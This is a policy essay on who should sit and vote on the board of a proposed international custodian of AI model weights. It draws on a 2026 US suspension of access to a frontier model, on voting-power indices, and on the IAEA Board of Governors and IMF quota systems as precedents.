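# Who sits and who votes on the board of an international custodian of AI model weights

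## What the custodian's board would decide, and how voting power is measured

An international custodian of AI model weights would keep copies of the most capable AI models and give states access to them under agreed conditions. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without help from the company that trained it. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for securing AI systems. Only a few countries, the producer states, have companies or agencies that do it. The custodian would serve the other countries, the beneficiary states, which can use the leading commercial models only as long as a foreign company and its government allow it.

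No international custodian of AI model weights appears to exist. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts forty-nine proposals for international AI bodies. One of its seven categories covers bodies that distribute benefits or access, but the review leaves open whether these bodies should decide by consensus or by simple majority. A government would want to know that before joining a custodian. For now, the evidence has to come from older institutions that hold or ration other things, such as money, seeds and nuclear fuel, and some of these are better analogies than others.

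### What a deposit involves

A producer deposits weights by giving the custodian a copy of the file. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led alliance for building frontier models, describes two ways to give users access to a model. Users can reach it through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model running on somebody else's machines. Or the alliance can transfer the model to a licensed entity in another participating state, which then serves users from there. A custodian would have the same choice between running the model for a beneficiary state and handing over a copy.

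*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against the open release of the most capable systems, points out that a developer hosting a model can monitor and limit its use, update its safeguards or revoke access. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses these controls over that copy, and the new holder can remove the safety mechanisms or pass the file on. The same would apply to a custodian, so its board could reverse a decision to host a model but not a decision to hand over the weights. Producer states would probably insist on hosting, and beneficiary states would probably ask for the weights.

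However, a copy of the weights is of little use to a state that lacks the hardware to run them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends clusters of sixty-four or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) for serving its Kimi K3 model.

The board's votes matter only while the custodian actually controls the weights and the machines. *AI Security Priorities* describes protecting weights against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. It expresses hope that special hardware could one day enforce custody and so back up international promises about who may use a model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses escrow, in which a state hands resources to another party as a pledge, and raises two worries: a state with powerful AI might steal the resources back,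 and whoever controls the escrow might destroy them. That discussion concerns pledges by the United States, with chips as one example, and applies only partly to model weights. A producer that keeps its original weights has no need to steal the custodian's copy, though it might want that copy destroyed. Encrypting the file and splitting the key among several holders would help against some of these threats.

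### The cut-off of June 2026

The fear of losing access came true in June 2026. On 9 June the US company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the company thought the finding too minor to justify a recall. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

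The order was an export control, a government restriction on what foreigners may obtain. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known US use of such powers against a particular frontier model. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nineteen days. Mythos 5 returned earlier, but the government's approval of 26 June covered only a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

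The interruption was short, the stated ground was security, Americans lost access to the models too, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A beneficiary state should still worry about how the matter was decided. The order took effect at once. Anthropic's executives and US officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, then settled the matter, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Around the same time, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved.

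Foreign governments could only plead for access. At the G7 summit of 15 to 17 June, a few days after the order, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, and the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down, as Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reported. France is a rich ally, and most beneficiary states have neither its seat at the G7 nor an AI industry to fund.

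Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, write that those other states, in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere, depend on systems that foreign companies design, under governance frameworks that they mostly had no part in shaping. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that most nations will refuse binding rules on extreme AI risks if the countries that have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it. He points to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which promised peaceful technology in return for restraint, a promise that much of the Global South thinks was poorly kept.

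Stauffacher's remedy is open models that any country can download, together with shared regional computing. Some states would still need a custodian, partly because companies and governments can reverse a decision to release models openly. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises planners to treat the availability of any particular open model as a policy that may change, and to keep lawfully obtained weights along with the means to run them. A custodian would keep these for states that cannot do so alone. It would also hold models that their makers will never release openly.

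### Six decisions

The board of such a body would have at least six kinds of decision to take.

| Decision | What the board settles | How a beneficiary state can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Whether a state gets access to a deposited model | The board refuses, or delays until the model is out of date |
| Suspension | Whether a state loses access that it already has | Services that rely on the model stop |
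| Release criteria | The conditions that every applicant must meet | A majority adopts a condition that the state cannot meet |
| Admission | Which states may join | The state stays outside, or new members dilute its votes |
| Head | Who runs the staff and prepares the board's business | The head favours the producers' cases |
| Budget | How much computing, security and staff the custodian can pay for | The custodian has the weights and too few machines to run them |

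Beneficiary states most need protection from the board's decisions to suspend access. A state that loses access after three years may have rebuilt its tax office or its hospital records around the model, whereas a state that fails to obtain a release is no worse off than before it applied. The Fable 5 order caused a similar problem on a smaller scale. Companies had used Fable 5 for only three days, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review still told them to search their internal tools, customer workflows and code systems for anything that called the suspended models.

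Two of the other decisions can have the same effect as suspension, though more slowly. If the board tightens the release criteria and applies them to existing users, it has suspended somebody without naming them. Refusing a state each new release has a similar effect over time, because its model ages while others receive newer ones. So a strong safeguard on suspension would be worth little if a bare majority could change the criteria.

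The default matters as much as the vote, because it determines how many votes it takes to cut off someone's access. If access continues until the board ends it, the states that want to cut someone off must assemble enough votes to act. If access lapses every year unless the board renews it, they need only enough votes to block the renewal, which is usually far fewer, and nobody has to propose a suspension.

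### Members, seats and votes

Whether a state is a member of an international body, whether it sits on the board, and how the board counts its vote are separate matters, though talk of having "a say" often conflates them. The United Nations, for example, has 193 member states, but only fifteen sit on the Security Council, and only five of those can veto a substantive resolution alone. A custodian could admit every country and still leave all suspension decisions to a dozen of them. It could also fill half its board with beneficiary states and give them votes too small to affect its decisions.

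A seat without a vote is still worth having, because it lets a state see the board's papers, hear the case against it and ask for a delay. That is more than any foreign government had on 12 June. But a state needs votes, or allies with votes, to stop a suspension. How many it needs depends on the threshold, which is the share of the votes a proposal must win to pass.

A blocking minority is the smallest group of votes that can stop a proposal. Suppose a board has 100 votes, of which the beneficiary states hold 40 and the producers hold 60. If a suspension needs 60 votes, the producers can suspend anyone. If it needs 61, the blocking minority is 40, and the beneficiary states can stop a suspension as long as none of them votes with the producers. If it needs 75, the blocking minority falls to 26, so the beneficiary states can lose 14 votes and still block it. But if the threshold counts only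 votes cast, each absent beneficiary state makes a suspension easier. And if the statutes bar a state from voting in its own case, the group has fewer than 40 votes whenever one of its members faces suspension.

### Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

Voting power means how often a member's vote changes the outcome, and it can differ greatly from the member's share of the votes. Lionel Penrose showed this in 1946, as *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) recounts. Suppose state A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. B and C have equal voting power, because each one's vote changes the outcome only when A votes yes and the other votes no.

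Three groups can pass a proposal: A with B, A with C, and all three together. B and C together have 50 votes and fail. A member is decisive in a winning group if the proposal would fail without its vote. A is decisive in all three groups. B is decisive only when it votes with A alone, because when all three vote yes, A and C have enough votes without it. C is likewise decisive only when it votes with A alone. Of the five decisive positions, A has three and B and C have one each, so C, with one vote, has as much power as B, with 49.

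This count is the Penrose-Banzhaf index. If ηᵢ stands for the number of winning groups in which member i is decisive, and there are n members, the index is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

which gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. *Voting in the European Union* sets beside it an absolute version, ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that member i turns out to be decisive when every combination of votes is equally likely. Here that comes to 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The absolute figure has a handy reading, which *Voting Power* (2012) spells out: it is the chance that a proposal passes if the member votes yes, minus the chance that it passes if the member votes no. When C votes yes, a proposal passes half the time. When C votes no, it passes a quarter of the time.

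Another measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, is based on every possible order in which the members could join a coalition one at a time. Each member's score is the share of those orders in which that member brings the coalition over the threshold. A scores 2/3, and B and C score 1/6 each. The two measures differ on how much power A has, but both give B and C equal power.

Neither tells a beneficiary state quite what it wants to know, because getting a release through and stopping a suspension are different abilities. James Coleman separated them in 1971. In the definitions that *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) gives, with W for the number of winning groups,

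power to initiate = ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − W)

power to prevent = ηᵢ / W

The first is the share of losing groups that the member could make win by joining, and the second is the share of winning groups that it could make lose by leaving. The two are equal when exactly half of all possible groups win. The gap between them grows as the threshold rises and fewer groups win, as the same three states show.

| Threshold | Winning groups | Penrose-Banzhaf index (A, B, C) | Power to initiate (A, B, C) | Power to prevent (A, B, C) |
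|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | AB, AC, ABC | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 67 | AB, ABC | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 100 | ABC | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 1, 1, 1 |

In this example, a two-thirds threshold removes all of C's voting power, although negotiators often offer that threshold as a protection for small members. A and B can pass any proposal together, and neither can pass one with only C's support, so C's vote never changes the outcome. B gains a veto, although its number of votes has not changed. Unanimity fully protects C against suspension, but it also means C needs every member's consent to get a release. A single threshold for all six decisions therefore serves a beneficiary state badly. Such a state should want a threshold for suspension high enough that its likely allies can block it, and a low threshold for release. Producer states will probably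 want the reverse.

Drafters cannot produce every distribution of power by adjusting the votes, as *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) notes. With three voters, the Penrose-Banzhaf index can take only four forms, whatever votes the treaty assigns: the three in the table and a fourth in which one state decides everything. Larger boards allow many more, but the index is harder to calculate. A board of 35 has about 34 billion possible groups, and *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (2012) explains that the problem belongs to a class with no known method that stays fast as membership grows. Computers can handle boards of realistic size, but a delegation working by hand will not see how much power its votes give it.

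The more serious weakness is that these indices ignore alliances. Penrose-Banzhaf treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, which suits voters who decide independently, but states do not vote that way. If C depends on A for loans and always votes with it, the two act as one member with 51 votes, and B, to which the index assigned a fifth of the power, has none. If B and C always vote together instead, under the same votes and threshold, they have 50 votes against A's 50. Nothing then passes unless both sides agree, so the pair has as much power as A. Anyone assessing a draft statute for a beneficiary state would do well to run the calculation at least twice, once with every state voting independently and once with the probable blocs as single voters, and to trust the second result more where the blocs are already obvious.

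## The IAEA Board of Governors: seats reserved for the technically most advanced

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Its Board of Governors has always kept some seats for the states most advanced in that technology, and the agency's members have argued about this arrangement for seventy years. Producer states would probably want the same arrangement on a custodian's board.

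The IAEA is best known for its inspectors, but its founders also meant it to hold and distribute nuclear material, so the comparison with a custodian of weights is closer than it may look. The IAEA's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) allows members to make material available to the agency, which must protect whatever it holds against theft, sabotage and seizure. The Board decides how to use the material, and a donor cannot insist that it go to a particular project. The agency must also avoid storing large amounts of fissile material in any one country or region. A custodian of weights would need rules on all of these points. The Board can also call for the return of material if a state breaks the terms, but this power would not work well for weights because a state that sends back a file may have kept a copy.

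At the IAEA, different bodies make the six decisions that a custodian's board would face. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, makes some of them, either alone or with the Board. In all the votes, only members present and voting count.

| Decision | Who takes it at the IAEA | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The Board, when it approves a project that needs agency material or equipment | Simple |
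| Suspension | The Board suspends assistance; the General Conference suspends membership rights | Simple for assistance, two-thirds for membership rights |
| Release criteria | The Statute lists points that the Board must consider, so removing one takes an amendment | Two-thirds of the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members |
| Admission | The General Conference, on the Board's recommendation | Simple |
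| Head | The Board appoints the Director General, and the General Conference approves | Simple, unless either body chooses two-thirds |
| Budget | The Board proposes, and the General Conference approves | Two-thirds in both |

If a beneficiary state fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time, a simple majority of the Board can cut off its assistance. Suspending its rights as a member requires a two-thirds majority, so the state could lose its uranium while it still has a vote.

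### How Article VI fills the seats

The Board has 35 members with one vote each. Article VI of the IAEA Statute reserves some of the seats for technically advanced members. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing source materials such as uranium. The Statute also lists eight areas of the world (North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East), and the Board adds the most advanced member of any area that has none of the ten. In practice, the Board designates 13 members.

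The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and the two remaining Asian and Pacific areas one each. The last two seats can each go to one of several areas in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. An elected member cannot be re-elected to the same kind of seat for the next term, but the Board can designate the same state every year.

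The Board needs a two-thirds majority to decide the budget and a simple majority for nearly everything else. A simple majority can also vote to require two-thirds for other kinds of questions, but this is a weak safeguard for a minority, because the same majority could presumably reverse the requirement.

Each board member has one vote, so voting power is equal at any one meeting, but over the years it differs greatly between states. The agency has about 180 members. Excluding the 13 designated members and the 12 that cannot stand for election, about 155 states share 11 vacancies a year. On average, each of them gets a two-year term about once every 14 years, while the United States and Russia are always on the board.

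### Eleven of the twelve drafters took reserved seats

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history based on the agency's archives, traces the arrangement to a draft that the United States circulated in the summer of 1955. The draft proposed a board of 16, with ten seats for states that had something to contribute. Five of those would go to the most important contributors of technical help and nuclear material, and five to other main producers and contributors. The remaining six seats would go to elected members.

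Other governments disliked it. Burma feared a "monopoly", Denmark objected to sorting nations into unequal groups, and Egypt wanted any country that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, the atomic age would bring "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, then one of the main producers of source material, replied that without the producers there would be no agency, so they were entitled to seats.

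Producers of AI models could fairly make nearly the same argument as Belgium, because a custodian is useless if no one deposits weights with it. But the argument only justifies giving producers enough power on the board to get them to join, which may be much less than they ask for.

Twelve states negotiated the final text in Washington in early 1956. They agreed on 23 seats: ten for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their area, two for producers of source material, one for a supplier of technical assistance, and ten for elected members. According to the lists Mayhew reproduces, eleven of the twelve held designated seats on the first Board. The exception was Belgium, which the Statute listed among four countries eligible for the producers' seats. India, which had warned about colonialism, sat as the most advanced state in South Asia. Beneficiary states that want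 fair rules for a custodian should try hard to join the group that drafts them.

States outside the group did badly. At the 1956 conference on the Statute, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two guaranteed elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, then a single area. The proposal failed, on a tied vote according to South Africa's delegate. The area relied instead on an unwritten gentlemen's agreement, which not every government considered binding. The same delegate later said the negotiators had understood that one of the three elected seats not tied to any area would go to Africa and the Middle East, and the other two to Latin America.

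In 1957 Morocco stood for the promised seat and lost, and the three seats went to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey. In 1961 the General Conference approved by acclamation an amendment giving the area more elected seats, but at the same session it failed to elect the African candidate. India's representative called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend with every right except a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership". The General Conference again elected no African country in 1962. African candidates succeeded only after February 1963, when the amendment came into force and wrote three elected seats for the area into Article VI. Congo and Morocco won two of those seats that year.

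Later amendments added more elected seats than designated ones, and the 1973 amendment abolished the separate seats for producers and for suppliers of assistance. The last column below gives the number of votes needed to block a two-thirds decision when every member votes.

| Composition | Designated | Elected | Total | Votes that block two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 8 |
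| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 12 |
| Since 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 12 |
| 1999 amendment, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | 15 |

At first the designated members, voting together, could have passed anything that needed only a simple majority. They lost that majority in 1973, but they have always had enough votes to block a budget. In 1985 Belgium praised a Spanish plan for a Board of 44 because it preserved this "blocking third", and thought no revision could succeed without one. But the group was hardly a bloc, since it included both the United States and the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War.

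### Nobody has defined "most advanced"

In 1969 the United States acknowledged that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members", although the Statute makes no state permanent. The same states stay because they sit on the outgoing Board, which chooses who fills these seats next, and no formula exists that could remove them.

Members have tried to write criteria for allocating seats. In 1988 a working group tested six, including population, nuclear power and financial contributions, and decided that relying on any one of them was futile. In the 1990s a group of experts drew up a long list of indicators, which the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces. They include the number of power reactors, the capacity to enrich uranium, patents and researchers with doctorates. The experts broadly agreed on the list but not on how much each item should count. They were also divided on whether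 to include a state's financial contributions, or its record on safeguards and non-proliferation.

A custodian would have the same difficulty, because computing power, chip production, research output and the strength of a country's best model would each give a different ranking, and the rankings could change within a year or two. Only a few states build frontier models, so a custodian that copied the rule of ten would also have to designate states that build none, which might suit beneficiary states.

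Conduct is not part of the test, so a state can keep its seat while other members condemn it. In June 2026 the Board designated Russia again for 2026–27. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), the European Union called it unacceptable that a designated member continued to violate another member's sovereignty and territorial integrity. But the EU accepted that the decision followed Article VI and took note of it. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), by contrast, Russia had to win an election to keep its seat, and it lost.

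Beneficiary states could reasonably disagree about which outcome is better. A designated seat keeps an unpopular power on the board, which helps any state that relies on that power's support but not a state it has invaded.

### Why the rule is so hard to change

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa then had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23%, but only 15% of the board's seats. The United States replied that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography. Niger's delegate thought it absurd that regions with the main uranium producers should struggle to be heard. Belgium had made much the same argument twenty years earlier, but this time it failed.

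Twenty-two years of consultations followed. Midway through, in 1984, China joined the agency, and the Board agreed to add a designated seat for it "unanimously and even without any discussion", as Mayhew recounts. China took its seat that year, long before the amendment formally entered into force, so the members could evidently change the Board quickly to make room for a nuclear power.

On 1 October 1999, after some states had spent two decades asking for more elected seats, the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43. The IAEA's lawyers promote the amendment as a way to give more member states the chance to serve. But only three of the eight new seats would be elected. The other five would be designated, raising the designated share from 37% to 42%.

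Even so, the amendment is still not in force, because it must meet two conditions:

- Two-thirds of all member states must accept it.
- The Board must adopt a list that puts every member state in one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm it. Each vote needs 90% of those present and voting.

*Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists 70 states that have accepted the amendment, most recently Senegal on 8 April 2026. As of 2025, the amendment needed 120 acceptances, up from 96 in 2007, because the requirement rises as new members join the agency. Only ten states have accepted it since the middle of 2017, and at that pace the remaining fifty acceptances would take more than forty years even if no other states joined the agency.

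The privileged states' wish to protect their position cannot fully explain the missing acceptances. The United States, Russia, China, India and Australia have not accepted, but Japan, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada have. Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria have not accepted either, although they were three of the five states that began the campaign in 1977. Perhaps three more elected seats among so many candidates are not worth the trouble of ratification.

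The requirement for a list may be the harder condition to meet. It arose mainly from a dispute over Israel. The Arab states would not accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a peace settlement, and the 90% majority needed to approve the list let them prevent this. If all 35 Board members vote, four can block the list. Mayhew asked a number of governments whether a draft list existed. Some said that even having one would be too sensitive, and others said that there were several.

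A custodian's founders should therefore assume that the first board they agree on will last for decades. They could avoid this by writing a treaty that adjusts the seats automatically. Spain proposed a similar formula in 1982, under which the Board would grow with the agency's membership. Most developing countries paid it little attention and kept pressing for their own proposal, which also failed.

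### States that belong to no area

Twelve member states cannot sit on the Board, because they belong to none of the eight areas and Article VI fills every seat by area or from among the most technically advanced members. The existing members of each area group, not the agency's secretariat, decide which states to admit, and nothing obliges them to admit any.

Kazakhstan spent more than thirty years trying to join a regional group, although it met its obligations as a member and hosts the agency's fuel bank, a reserve of uranium for states whose suppliers cut them off. It got in only by announcing, shortly before the 2025 General Conference, that it would run for a Far East seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. After negotiations on the conference floor, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless somebody objected by November, and Kazakhstan became a member.

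Smaller states have less leverage. In one paper, a group of sympathetic governments proposed areas for the states that don't belong to one, including Fiji, Samoa, Tonga, Nepal, Cambodia, Laos and Israel. Under a proposal in another note, a group that left an application unanswered would lose, one time only, its right to nominate a candidate for one of its seats. Neither proposal has made progress. In 2023 the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to be flexible.

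A custodian of weights would exist to serve states like these. It could avoid the problem by assigning every state to a group on the day it joins, or by letting any state without a group stand for an open seat.

### Do the designated seats decide anything?

The recent votes on Iran offer a test, because they were contested and had serious consequences. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany sponsored all four resolutions below. Iran had no seat on the Board, so it could not vote.

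| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is not complying with its safeguards obligations | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must comply fully and give information on its enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran must account for its uranium and admit inspectors | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 9 September 2026 | The Director General must report Iran to the UN Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

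The Board votes behind closed doors, so the totals come from diplomats who spoke to reporters. *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) gives the June 2025 figures, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* gives those for November, Ynetnews gives those for June 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives those for September.

*Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) has a full list of who voted yes in June 2025, the only vote for which such a list is available. Combining the list with the number of designated seats in each area gives a fairly firm count of how the designated members voted. The United States and Canada, which hold the two North American seats, voted yes. So did Australia, Japan and all eight members from Western Europe, four of which are designated. Russia and China voted no. India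 and South Africa, almost certainly the designated members for their areas, abstained. Latin America's designated seat belonged to either Brazil, which abstained, or Argentina, which voted yes.

| 12 June 2025 | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 designated members | 8 or 9 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| 22 elected members | 10 or 11 | 1 | 8 or 9 | 2 |

The designated members supported the resolution more strongly than the elected members did, but it would have passed in either group voting alone.

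The reports on the 2026 votes name only the three opponents, Russia, China and Niger. Because Russia and China are designated members, at most 11 designated members can have voted yes. At least ten elected members therefore supported the June resolution, and at least twelve, a majority of all the elected seats, supported the September one. The Board's membership, as listed by the IAEA (2025), did not change between November 2025 and September 2026, and neither did the number of opponents. The sponsors' four extra votes match the fall in abstentions from 12 to 8.

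Designated seats probably matter more before the vote than during it, and voting indices do not measure this earlier influence. All four sponsors hold designated seats, so they know they will still be on the Board and can draft a resolution, wait, return with a stronger text and spend months talking to undecided members. An elected member has two years and may need one of them to learn how the Board works.

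The outcome depended on both the threshold and how votes were counted. Only votes for and against count, so the abstentions did not help Iran. Even if every abstaining state had voted no, the resolutions would still have passed, by 19 to 14 in June 2025 and by 23 to 11 in September 2026. They would also have passed under a two-thirds rule based on votes cast, provided the same states abstained. But if the Statute had required two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, all four resolutions would have failed, the last of them by one vote.

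Members that fall behind on their dues can also lose their vote. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote in June 2025, and Venezuela could not take part in June 2026, according to the Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026). The member that missed the September vote was also in arrears. If a custodian adopted this rule, the poorer beneficiary states would probably lose their votes first.

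### The charge that the Board acts politically

In a joint statement on the day of the September vote, Iran, Russia and China argued that reporting Iran to the Security Council had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's mission also complained that the Board had adopted a "political resolution" without consensus. In a separate note, Iran's envoy pointed out that Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's June 2025 finding, and took this as proof of the sponsors' "hidden agenda" (Mint, *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*).

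The US ambassador, Wells Griffith, replied on behalf of the four sponsors. He said they had to hold Iran to account for refusing to meet its obligations, and that the resolution was needed to show that safeguards "are not optional".

The sponsors seem to have the better legal case, because Article XII of the Statute requires the Board to report to the Security Council any non-compliance it finds. The dispute also predates the fighting. Iran had failed for years to explain uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The timing of the attack does not prove that the sponsors wrote the June resolution to prepare for it.

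Iran's complaint is stronger about who chose when to act. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but waited fifteen months to report it, so it chose the date. By September 2026 one of the sponsors, the United States, had bombed Iranian nuclear sites and was at war with Iran. By then, Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites had also become one of the main grievances against Iran. A beneficiary state could accept every technical finding and still not want a state that is bombing it to draft the case for cutting it off.

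A custodian's statute could bar states from voting on the suspension of a country they are fighting. This would have changed very little in the Iran case, since the September resolution would still have passed by 22 to 3 without the American vote. Barring them from proposing a suspension would go further, because a less involved government would then have to propose it.

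## The IMF: votes in proportion to quotas

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, allocates votes mainly by how much money each member pays in. The United States has about 300 times as many votes as Niger there, while at the IAEA each has one. Producer states might well ask a custodian to allocate votes in a similar way to the IMF.

The IMF holds a common pool of money, and its board decides who may draw on it, on what terms, and when to stop lending. A custodian's board would make the same kinds of decision about models. However, money lent to one country is not available to another, whereas a custodian can copy model weights for every member at almost no cost. The computing power to run the models would be scarce, as money is.

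Each of the 191 members appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. The governors together hold all the IMF's powers but normally meet only once a year, according to the IMF. They delegate most decisions to an Executive Board of 25 directors, which the IMF says meets several times a week.

### How a member's votes add up

Each IMF member pays a subscription, called its quota. It pays up to a quarter in widely accepted currencies and the rest in its own currency, and gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of quota, as vLex's *What are quotas?* explains. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, and its value is based on a basket of five major currencies.

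Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, whatever its size. All the basic votes together make up 5.502% of the total. The IMF's 2008 reform package keeps that share constant as quotas grow. If Q is the sum of all quotas in units of SDR 100,000, and n is the number of members, each member's basic votes are

b = (0.05502 / 0.94498) × Q / n

Quotas total about SDR 476 billion, so Q is about 4.76 million and b is about 1,450. Here are the calculations for three members, with rounded totals.

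| Member | Quota (SDR million) | Votes from quota | Basic votes | Total votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82,994 | 829,942 | 1,450 | 831,400 | 16.5% |
| China | 30,483 | 304,829 | 1,450 | 306,300 | 6.1% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | 14.8 | 148 | 1,450 | 1,600 | 0.03% |

Basic votes give São Tomé and Príncipe about ten times the voting share its quota alone would. It still has only one vote for every 520 the United States has.

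The IMF's founders gave each member 250 basic votes, and that number did not change for over sixty years. Quotas grew many times over, so basic votes fell from more than 11% of the total to about 2%. The 2008 reform roughly tripled them and fixed their share. A custodian should promise its small members a fixed percentage of the votes, because a fixed number would probably become a smaller share over time, as it did at the IMF.

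### The formula, and how little it settles

The IMF has a formula for what each member's share of quotas ought to be. In the version agreed in 2008, it is

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each of the four variables is the member's share of the world total, weighted as the IMF specifies. GDP is a blend of output at market exchange rates (60%) and output adjusted for differences in prices between countries (40%), which the IMF introduced with this formula. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments and receipts across its borders. Variability measures how much a country's receipts and capital flows swing from year to year, as a sign of how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves are a country's holdings of foreign currency and similar assets.

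The exponent of 0.95 helps small countries a little. It multiplies a share of 20% by about 1.08 and a share of 0.01% by about 1.58. The IMF then scales the results to add up to 100%.

Quota formulas have been fitted to political decisions from the start. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who wrote the first one in 1943, recalled in his memoir that his superior, Harry Dexter White, had told him roughly what quotas it should give the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Mikesell then tried different variables and weights until the results were close to those targets.

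The current formula only guides negotiations, and actual quotas can stay far from it for years. The formula would give China roughly twice its present share. Japan's quota, at 6.47% of the total, is still slightly larger than China's 6.40%, although China's economy is several times the size. Unlike IAEA members, who could not agree how to measure technical advancement, the IMF's members agreed on a formula, but the states that would lose share under it have not applied it in full.

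### How 16.5% of the votes becomes a veto

The United States has 16.49% of the votes. Without its support, a proposal can get at most 83.51%, so the United States can block anything that needs 85%. No other member can do this alone. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14.2%, slightly too little to block such a proposal.

| Majority needed | Decisions |
|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Approving a loan and its conditions; barring a member from borrowing; admitting a member; choosing the Managing Director; the administrative budget |
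| 70% of all votes | Setting the interest rate on ordinary loans; suspending a member's voting rights |
| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas; changing the number of directors; creating new SDRs; selling gold; expelling a member; amending the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty |

An expulsion also needs a majority of the governors, and an amendment needs three-fifths of the members, so some smaller countries have to agree.

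The 85% threshold was chosen deliberately. The original Articles required 80% of the votes for an amendment. An amendment that took effect in 1978 raised this to 85% as the American share was falling towards 20%, so the United States kept its veto. A custodian's founders should consider thresholds and vote shares together, because a state that gives up votes can recover its veto by asking for a higher threshold.

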